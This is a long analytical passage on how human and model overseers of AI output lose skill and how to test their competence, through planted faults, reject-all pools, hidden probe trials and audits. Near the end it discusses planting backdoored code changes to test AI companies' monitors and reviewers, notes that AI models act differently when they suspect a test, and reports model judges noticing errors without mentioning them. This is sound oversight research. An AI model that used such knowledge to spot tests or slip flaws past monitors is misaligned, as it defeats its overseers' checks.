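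Yao calls the slower growth "erosion", but the term refers to skill that people failed to gain, and the analysis didn't check whether they lost skill they already had. The measure of AI use is also doubtful. The pattern didn't suddenly become more common when ChatGPT came out, and the difference between newer and older users was largest on fairly hard problems, not the easy ones that AI could solve most reliably. Yao accepts that a gradual change in how people practise might explain it.

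Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%. On four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, the share of correct answers fell from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest. This drop is between problems, not over time, so it isn't evidence of lost skill. On the hardest problem, the share of respondents who thought they were right was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were, and fewer thought they could prove their answer. Respondents judged their own success poorly, but we can't tell whether AI use was the cause, because the study had no comparison group and surveyed different people each time.

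### From operating to monitoring

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described this worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A designer automates the tasks that a machine can do and leaves the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But manual skill fades without use, so the operator may be out of practice just when a failure is likely to require more skill than usual. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running the plants manually, which the next generation would have no chance to do.

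Airline pilots have since provided some of the best evidence. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 pilots flew a landing approach manually in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total flying experience. Pilots weren't assigned to their routes at random, but the results are close to what we would expect if even very experienced people need to keep practising.

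Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and scan the instruments, although they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Margondai and colleagues consider aviation the best-established model for what automation does to skill. Similarly, an engineer who has spent years choosing patches might still type correct code but have trouble working out why a reminder arrived late. Oversight includes working out what has gone wrong, so such a loss would affect it as well as production.

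*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) describes how machine translation, even before generative AI, turned much of a translator's job into post-editing, or correcting a machine's draft. Post-editing usually pays less than translating from scratch. Rajpal argues that freelance writers and programmers now face the same change. Clients produce a draft with AI and pay a freelancer to repair it, so hours that used to build the freelancer's skill now go into removing the machine's errors. This is a prediction, and Rajpal doesn't measure anyone's skill. If Rajpal is right about post-editing, selecting should weaken skill at least as much, because a selector doesn't even rewrite sentences.

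Recruiters have always worked mainly by choosing among candidates. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. The recruiters believed that they made the final decision, but AI had often written the job requirements, the criteria for scoring interviews and the summaries of what applicants said. Several described losing expertise, a problem that seemed worst among junior recruiters. The evidence is all self-reported, and the interviewers phrased their questions about deskilling to make it easier to admit. Still, it suggests that people who select can also lose practice in setting the standards they select by.

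### Recognition outlasts recall

If the engineer is losing the ability to write patches, her record of choosing the best one may not show it, partly because people can recognise things long after they stop being able to recall them.

Bahrick, Bahrick and Wittlinger (1975), in *Fifty Years of Memory for Names and Faces*, tested 392 people who had left high school at various times, some almost half a century earlier. People who had left 35 years earlier could pick out their classmates' faces from yearbook photographs almost as well as those who had left recently. But the longer ago people had left, the worse they did at recalling classmates' names without help. Testing them only on picking out faces would have suggested that they had forgotten hardly anything.

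This can happen even when both abilities fade because of the same loss of memory. Suppose each thing the engineer learned about the booking site has a strength in her memory, and these strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. She can recall anything with a strength above 0 and recognise anything above −1.5. If the average strength is 1, she can recall 84% of what she learned and recognise 99%. If the average falls to 0, she can recall 50% and recognise 93%. Her score therefore falls by 34 percentage points on a test of recall and 6 on a test of recognition.

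Davidson and colleagues trained language models on invented facts. The models' ability to supply those facts also declined faster than their ability to confirm them.

Choosing between patches is harder than recognising a face, because the engineer has to work out what each patch does. To see that patch C breaks the calendar export, she may have to recall that the export uses the function C changes, and nothing in the patch will remind her. Recognition is more likely to keep her record of choices good when the patches differ in familiar ways, such as when one merely rewrites a test. It also helps only with what she once learned. After five years, much of the site's code will be new to her, and a newcomer who has only ever chosen between patches has no earlier knowledge to draw on.

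### Choosing gives less practice

People tend to remember what they have produced better than what they have read. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave some people pairs of related words to read. Others saw the first word of each pair and only the first letter of the second. Those who had to come up with the second word remembered it better. Psychologists have found this generation effect many times since.

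Trying to recall something also strengthens the memory more than seeing it again. In an experiment by Roediger and Karpicke (2006), students read a short text and then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later, those who had reread it recalled 81%, compared with 75% for those who had tested themselves. A week later, the rereading group recalled 42% and the self-testing group 56%. Measuring the students only after five minutes would have made rereading look like the better method, even though it led to worse recall a week later. Fan describes this as an example of "desirable difficulties", which make practice feel harder but help the learning last longer, and suggests that an AI assistant may remove them along with the inconvenience.

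Programming students who use AI seem to remember less of their own work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 26 students wrote code without AI and 29 with it, then tried to recall a line of their submitted code. Immediately afterwards, 85% of those without AI recalled a line accurately, compared with 48% of those with it. In a later test, 4% of the students without AI couldn't recall any line, compared with 41% of those with AI. A student can forget a line and still understand the program, but the students without AI also scored higher on the whole retention quiz both times.

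Typing out an answer matters less than deciding what it should be. Some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers pasted the AI's code and others copied it out by hand. Those who copied it took longer but did no better on the quiz. They had typed the code without having to decide what to write.

Whether people learn less from choosing an answer than from producing one depends partly on whether they see the correct answer afterwards. Kang, McDermott and Roediger (2007) compared multiple-choice with short-answer practice tests on texts that people had read. Short-answer practice led to better results on a later test when people were shown the correct answers, but multiple choice worked better when they weren't, probably because many people failed to produce an answer and so had nothing to learn from. Similarly, if the engineer tries to write a hard fix, fails and never sees a correct one, she could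 learn less than from comparing four patches. If she could manage the fix with some effort, writing it is probably better practice.

These experiments on memory make it plausible that people who choose among AI outputs for a living will lose more of their skill than people who keep producing work themselves. However, none of the experiments involved people who do such choosing for a living, and the size of the loss is unknown.

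### Better candidates, weaker judge

The engineer's results may improve even if she also gets worse at selecting, because the AI is improving. Under the selection formula, her average gain from choosing among four patches is about 1.03 × ρ × σ, where ρ is her validity as a judge and σ is the spread of quality among the patches. Suppose σ is 1 and we set the average quality of the patches the AI produces today to 0.

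| | Average patch | Judge validity (ρ) | Gain from choosing | Average chosen patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Later | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

Her validity has halved, so given two patches, she would now pick the better one 63% of the time instead of 80%. Yet the patches she merges are better than before, because the AI's improvement added 0.5 and her decline took away only 0.41. A manager who tracks the quality of her merged patches would conclude that she is doing slightly better. If the AI's patches had improved by 1 instead of 0.5, her results would be better than before even if she chose at random.

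The same thing happens when a patch either works or doesn't. Suppose each of four patches has an independent 40% chance of being correct, and the engineer always finds a correct one if there is one. She will merge a correct patch 87% of the time. If a later model writes correct patches 90% of the time, someone who picks one without reading any of them will merge a correct patch 90% of the time.

Decisions about whether to accept a patch can also get worse without anyone noticing. Suppose 10 of every 100 patches the engineer reviews have a serious fault and she catches eight of them, so two get through. Later, only three in 100 have such a fault, but she catches 40% of them instead of 80%. An average of 1.8 per 100 then get through, slightly fewer than before. She also sees fewer faults to learn from, and those that remain in better patches may well be harder to spot.

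Even a manager who compares the engineer's choices with the average patch can't be sure that a smaller gain means the engineer has lost skill. If the model's patches become more alike, so that σ falls from 1 to 0.5, her gain will also be only 0.41, even though her skill is unchanged and her validity is still 0.8.

This result follows from arithmetic, so it holds whether or not selecting causes any loss of skill. It would also hold for an engineer who judged worse because she was tired. No one knows whether the figures resemble those at any real company, because employers would have to measure the quality of the candidates and the validity of the judge over several years to find out.

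### What has been measured in the same people

Researchers have measured several parts of this process, each in different people. Learners who leave the work to AI often do worse soon afterwards when they work without it. Pilots who do less manual flying tend to fly less precisely. People can recognise some things decades after they stop being able to recall them. We infer from these findings that an engineer's record of choosing patches would stay good while her ability to write them declined.

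Testing this would require measuring both skills in the same people before and after a long period of selecting among AI outputs, which none of these studies did. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging and reading, but not choosing between programs or writing them. The puzzle experiment measured how well people solved puzzles without AI, but not how well they chose between solutions. Yao's data cover how people perform in contests, but not how they judge other people's programs. The recruiters described their choices but took no test. Fan reviewed experiments and records of millions of conversations, and found no design that links, on a large scale, how a person uses a general AI assistant to that person's later unaided skill.

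Skill at selecting work may decline along with skill at producing it, or neither may decline much. If both declined, a careful test of selection could still reveal the loss, though the quality of merged patches might not.

### Skills that evaluating may build

Defenders of the new division of labour can reply that evaluating is practice too. In a year, an engineer who compares four patches a day will see more ways to fix bugs than she would think of alone, including some better than her own. She may also get quicker at spotting patches that only make a test pass, which she would rarely have met in her own work.

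Some evidence from education suggests that evaluating work can help people produce better work, at least among students who are still learning to write and whose reviews include explaining what is wrong. In *Learning by Reviewing*, Cho and MacArthur (2011) had some physics students rate and comment on other students' laboratory reports, while others only read the reports or read something unrelated. The students who had reviewed reports then wrote better reports than the others.

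The experiments with AI also suggest that how much people learn depends heavily on what they do with its output. Bastani and colleagues gave some students a tutor that offered hints instead of solutions, and those students showed no detectable loss on the later exam. Among Shen and Tamkin's AI users, four who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Two who had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the more curious or able programmers may have chosen the better methods, but the first two groups both received finished code and learned very different amounts from it.

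Experienced people may benefit most from using AI. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted documents with or without AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did very well or very badly, which suggests that some learned from using AI while others relied on it instead of learning. Yao also cites a call-centre study in which workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they first used it.

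Training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, according to another study that Yao describes. But a chess computer replaces the opponent, and the player still has to think of every move. An engineer who picks from finished patches is more like a player who picks from moves that four computers suggest. That player might learn a lot if she first thought of her own move, or asked afterwards why the other moves were worse.

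The pilots Casner and colleagues studied also seemed to keep the mental skills of flying better the more actively they followed what the automation was doing. Monitoring can therefore preserve some skill, but a pilot can also watch the same instruments while thinking about something else. Selecting is similar. An engineer who writes down why patch C breaks the calendar export practises detecting errors, much as Cho and MacArthur's students did when they commented on reports. If she only clicks on patch B, she may make the same choice without that practice.

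## How to test whether an overseer is competent

Suppose the booking site's manager wants to know whether the engineer would notice that all four patches leave the text messages broken. The engineer's record of picking patch B doesn't show this, so the manager can give her a pool of patches that all have this fault, add a button for rejecting them all, and see whether she presses it.

| Test | What the judge sees | What the tester records | Main cost | How it can mislead |
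|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all | A pool with no acceptable candidate, mixed in with ordinary pools | Bad pools rejected, and good pools wrongly rejected | Making sure that every candidate is bad | Candidates may be so bad that anyone would reject them |
| Accept or reject | One output, with no alternatives | Bad outputs accepted, and good outputs rejected | Expert verdicts on the test outputs | Verdicts shift with how many bad outputs the judge expects |
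| Planted error | Normal-looking work with a fault added | Faults caught, and false alarms on clean work | Writing realistic faults and keeping them out of the product | Planted faults may differ from real ones |
| Locate and repair | A faulty output | The place named, the explanation and whether the repair works | Marking every explanation and repair | Telling the judge that there is a fault makes the task much easier |
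| Answer first | Only the task | What the judge says a good answer needs, before seeing any candidates | Extra time on each task | A good answer may differ from the tester's |
| Unaided production | The task, with no AI | Whether the finished work is correct, and how long it took | Time away from normal work | A good producer may still miss faults in other people's work |

A tester can build a reject-all pool by taking problems with known answers and removing the correct candidates, much as Wells removed the culprit's photograph from a line-up. The test also needs ordinary pools, because a judge who rejects everything would get full marks on the reject-all pools. From the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, the tester can separately measure how well a judge tells good answers from bad (d′) and how readily the judge says yes (the criterion). Many judges say yes too readily. In *SLMJury*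 (2026), a study of small language models as judges, about 60% to 65% of the three best judges' mistakes were acceptances of wrong answers.

### Asking where the fault is

A judge can reach the right decision without detecting the error. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), language models judged court cases containing a planted error by a lawyer. They adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, so a test that scored only the rulings would have passed nearly all of them. But the models named and corrected the error in only 9% of rulings. That share rose to 25% when their instructions included a duty to correct errors. Some models may have noticed the error and not mentioned it, and others may have remembered the real case instead of checking the record.

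People can also notice that something is wrong without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts gave an assessment with a planted error a lower agreement rating than a correct one 77% of the time, which is how often they would have chosen correctly between the two. But they rated only 44% of the flawed assessments low enough to count as catching the error, and they rated 10% of the correct ones that low too. They changed their own ratings of the videos almost as often after seeing a correct assessment (17%) as after seeing a wrong one (21%). A test of selection alone would therefore have greatly overstated these experts' skill at oversight.

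*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a test of whether a judge can locate a fault. The tester works out the answer independently, keeps one verified copy and introduces one known fault into a second copy. The judge must quote the faulty passage and recalculate any figures from the original data. The tester records the time taken and compares the results under neutral instructions with those when the judge is explicitly asked to look for errors.

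To test the engineer, the manager could take a patch that fixes both emails and text messages and delete the text-message part. The engineer would review it as usual, then the manager would tell her it contains a fault and ask her to look again. If she finds the fault only on the second attempt, she has the necessary knowledge but doesn't use it in ordinary reviews. If she still can't find it, she may need to learn more about the site.

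An overseer's confidence is a poor substitute for test results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried a new display of an agent's assumptions and the task's requirements. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

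### Testing before the AI's answer appears

In an answer-first test, the engineer reads the bug report and, before opening the patches, lists what any correct fix must do. If her list omits the text messages, she doesn't know enough to expect them. If the list includes them and she still approves patch B, she isn't comparing the patch with it. Writing the list may also help her avoid mistakes, since answering first can improve judgement.

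*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation and practise regularly without AI. It also suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong. If 10% of an AI's patches are faulty and the engineer has accepted the last 200, she can't have been reviewing them properly. But an override rate of 10% wouldn't show that she rejected the right patches.

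To test her own bug-fixing skill, the overseer could spend a day each quarter fixing bugs without AI. Bugs the team has already solved would do, if she hasn't seen the solutions. The first session should come before she stops writing patches, because a later decline in this skill may not show in the quality of her choices. A low score would be a reason to test her reviewing more closely, but it wouldn't by itself show that her reviews had become worse.

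### Tests hidden in ordinary work

Airports test security screeners while they work. Many countries require threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, bomb or other threat into the X-ray image of a real bag. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a screener who spots the threat learns immediately that it was a test, and one whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. Detection improved more at airports that adopted the system than at airports that didn't, perhaps partly because screeners found the work more engaging.

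Medical laboratories in the United States face a similar requirement. Alongside patients' samples, they must process samples whose results the tester knows and the laboratory doesn't, and they can face sanctions if they don't. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites both examples in a proposal for AI companies. The companies would plant flaws, such as code changes containing a backdoor, in AI agents' work and measure the share that neither automated monitors nor human reviewers catch.

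A company can't tell from the share of planted flaws that get through whether its automated monitors or its human reviewers are failing. If the monitors catch 95% of the flaws and the reviewers catch 40% of the rest, 3% get through, the same as if the monitors catch 40% and the reviewers catch 95% of the rest. To test the reviewers, the company would also have to plant some flaws in work the monitors have already checked. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind on the human reviewers at AI companies, although outside testers have tried to get flaws past the automated monitors.

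Radiology provides a direct comparison between hidden and open tests. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists over nine months. No radiologist reported recognising a test case. Later, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in one session, knowing it was an experiment. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the full group had missed 30% in ordinary work. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six radiologists in the session.

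### How rarity affects detection

Evans and colleagues think the radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in ordinary work because only about 1% of cases there were cancers, compared with 50% in the session. Wolfe and colleagues had reported this effect in 2005 with people searching cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

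Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong button. When 2% of pictures contained a target, people who couldn't correct their last answer missed 31% of targets, and those who could missed 10%. Fleck and Mitroff didn't expect such haste to explain misses in radiology, where doctors spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, while people in the experiment spent under three. The later mammogram results suggest that rarity can matter even without it. But the radiologists also knew that their answers in the session wouldn't affect a patient, so rarity wasn't the only difference.

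Wandering attention may be part of the reason people miss rare items. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Players of a mobile phone game about airport screening found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from the game and found that detection rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency.

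Rarity doesn't seem to affect selection in the same way. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues asked people which item in a picture looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was there. The target's rarity then made no difference. When other researchers also asked people whether the item they had picked really was the target, the effect of rarity returned. An overseer could therefore have a good record of picking the best candidate, yet accept a larger share of the bad ones as they become rare.

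These experiments all involve looking for something in an image. Reviewing a patch takes more reasoning, and we don't know how strongly the rarity of faults affects it. If the effect carries over, a test in which half the patches are faulty will make the engineer look better than she is in her daily work, where perhaps 3% are faulty.

Planted faults can also change the skill they measure. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, people searched pictures for a rare letter T or O. Adding pictures with known targets helped people find a letter only if the added pictures included that letter, so adding only Ts made them no better at finding Os. If the manager keeps planting broken calendar exports, the engineer may get very good at noticing those without getting better at noticing missing text messages. The manager should therefore plant many kinds of fault and use some of them only once.

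### How many planted faults are enough

To compare two detection rates, p₁ and p₂, the tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

planted faults in each period. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a change that hasn't happened to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 90% to 80%, n is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200. A fall from 90% to 70% needs only about 60 faults in each period, but a fall from 90% to 85% needs about 680.

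These numbers conflict with the need to keep faults rare. If the engineer reviews 100 patches a week and one of them contains a planted fault, she will take almost four years to see 200 faults. A team of 20 would take ten weeks, but the result would describe the team as a whole rather than any one engineer. The mammogram study had the same limitation. Each radiologist saw about eight test cases, about four of them with cancer. A radiologist who misses 30% of cancers would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Evans and colleagues therefore treated the whole group as one observer.

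Planting several faults in one piece of work saves time when testing an overseer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) put four errors in each scientific paper and found no measurable sign that an AI reviewer's chance of catching one depended on how serious the other three were. But the experiment couldn't show whether reviewers would have treated a paper with only one error differently, because every altered paper had four.

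### Adding a way to return nothing

A developer has to add a pass mark, set using outputs of known quality, before best-of-n can return nothing. Existing benchmarks provide pools of outputs for testing it. In the example from *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, 15.6% of problems had no correct patch, so a pipeline with a pass mark should return nothing for those. The developer should report how often it returns a patch anyway, and how often it returns nothing when the pool contains a correct patch. The test pools should be as large as those in real use, because the best of 16 bad patches is more likely to pass than the best of four.

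Once the pipeline is in use, testers can audit a random sample of the outputs it accepts. If all k audited outputs are sound, the testers can be 95% confident that no more than 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k, of the accepted outputs are faulty. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies this rule to AI-assisted work. The limit is about 5% after 60 clean audits and about 1% after 300. But the rule assumes that the auditors catch every fault in the outputs they check. If none of them thinks to look for a particular fault, 300 clean audits won't rule it out, even if every output has it.

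### Check items for labellers

Companies that employ data labellers often test them by mixing in items with known answers. A preference-labelling team could do the same with pairs in which the worse answer is more convincing and pairs in which both answers are unacceptable. Labellers would need a "neither is good enough" option for the second kind. They could also judge some answers one at a time, and mark the fault in a sample of those they reject.

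The choice of check items also affects how people label the other items. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 290 people on a medical labelling platform looked for cancerous blood cells. A third of the images were check items, after which people learned the correct answer. The rest were unlabelled, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the check items were cancerous too, people missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. When 50% were, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. A manager can therefore use check items to make labellers more willing to flag bad items, but should report misses and false alarms separately, because overall accuracy depends on the share of bad items.

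More labellers don't always solve the problem. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51% of cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images, and majority votes of seven people missed even more. Asking for probabilities helped. The platform experiment also tested a correction

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

which turns a stated probability p into a corrected one f, with α and β estimated from the check items. If α and β are both 1, an estimate of 30% becomes 54%, enough to flag the cell. With 20% of check items cancerous, groups of nine missed about 9% of cancerous cells after correction of both the individual estimates and the group average, compared with 28% for groups that gave yes-or-no answers. Labellers could state the chance that an answer is acceptable in the same way.

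### Testing a model judge under working conditions

A model judge can review thousands of planted errors in a day, but reproducing the conditions in which it will work is harder. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that models flagged fewer correct pieces of work as wrong after the conversation included an error and its repair. This happened in all 15 combinations of model and wording, but the models' ability to tell right from wrong did not detectably improve. The change was useful in that setting, but a test that starts a fresh conversation each time would give an inaccurate measure of how strict the model is in a longer one.

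How well a model oversees work also depends on its estimate of the error rate. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer given the rate of errors in drafts tended to check either everything or nothing. When told that the drafts were more reliable than they were, it let more errors through. The experiment covered only one reviewing model and one kind of task.

A judge that will work without reference answers should be tested without them. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), judges had higher error rates when they had no reference answer and had to solve each problem themselves before judging a response. Developers also need to test judges on recent work. In *HALLMARK* (2026), language models were much worse at spotting invented citations in material newer than their training data.

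When faults are rare, a judge can catch most of them and still be wrong about most of what it flags. If 2% of citations are invented, and a judge catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the real ones, only about 16% of its flags will be right. *HALLMARK* calculates a similar figure for the best independent checker at this fault rate. If a tester instead planted errors in half of the citations, 90% of the same judge's flags would be right.

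### Screening without an answer key

Developers often have no verified answers to test a judge on. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose six stages for screening a judge, and they tried the first five on a model that coaches dental hygiene students. They define what the judge should measure, look for missing or constant scores, compare the judge with two leading commercial models, test whether it favours its own model family, and check whether the final decision depends on which judge they use. They haven't carried out the sixth stage, in which experts would grade the responses without seeing the judges' scores.

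At the comparison stage, a judge passes a measure if its agreement with the commercial models is not detectably lower than their agreement with each other. Two of the three judges passed six of the seven measures, and the third passed one. The standard is modest because the correlations between the commercial models were only .34 to .58. It is also easier to pass with fewer responses, since a small sample can hide a real difference.

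An accident produced something closer to a planted-error test. The length limit cut off 35 of the coaching responses, nearly all of which had run on into repeated, unrelated or invented text. The judge that had earned a pass on only one measure gave these the same correctness score as the complete responses (.94). One of the two commercial models rated them slightly higher for completeness than the complete responses (.81 compared with .78), even though its scores were part of the standard for assessing the other judges.

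DeShong and colleagues point out that judges can agree because they share a bias. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, for example, three language models gave 252 verdicts on cases where Decider Choice, a model built to make decisions, had been confidently wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of them, compared with about 121 expected. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore includes the correlation between judges' errors in an audit, alongside accuracy, bias and whether a tester can trace how a verdict came about. Consistency isn't enough either. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), the results of a study of 102 items passed every check on how judges treat cloned responses but failed both strict checks on whether their judgements were useful. A developer needs some verified answers to show that a judge is good, although screening can rule out a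 bad one with little effort.

### Objections to planted faults

The simplest objection is that these tests are expensive. If a planted fault takes half an hour to write and check, 200 take 100 hours, and someone has to make sure that none reaches customers. For the mammogram study, the researchers had to invent names and records and keep the test cases out of the official reports. A company can save money by testing most heavily where a missed fault would do the most harm, but it will then know less about how well the rest of its work is overseen.

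Planted faults may also differ from the ones that matter. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) used 100 planted errors spread evenly over several categories, and acknowledges that the errors AI reviewers often miss may be the most common and important. It suggests giving more weight to categories with low catch rates, so that if reviewers catch only 10% of one kind, the tester assumes there are ten times as many. If a reviewer catches 90% of one kind of error and 10% of another, the average is 50% with equal weights but 18% with the suggested ones. The score can therefore depend more on the assumed mix of errors than on the reviewer.

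Records of real defects can help a tester decide which defects to plant when testing an overseer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether they discovered each defect during review, after review or only once the work was in use. If a defect in either of the last two groups was present at review, the reviewer missed it, and a tester can plant similar ones in new work. These records still leave out defects that nobody has noticed yet.

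Finally, judges may learn to recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, for example because of visible flaws in the image, which a screener could learn to spot instead of weapons. In code, a planted fault might stand out because its style differs from the AI's. Pistillo and colleagues warn that both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so test results probably overstate how much they catch in ordinary work. A tester can check whether reviewers recognise the tests by asking them to guess which patches were planted. If they guess no better than chance, recognition is unlikely to explain their scores.
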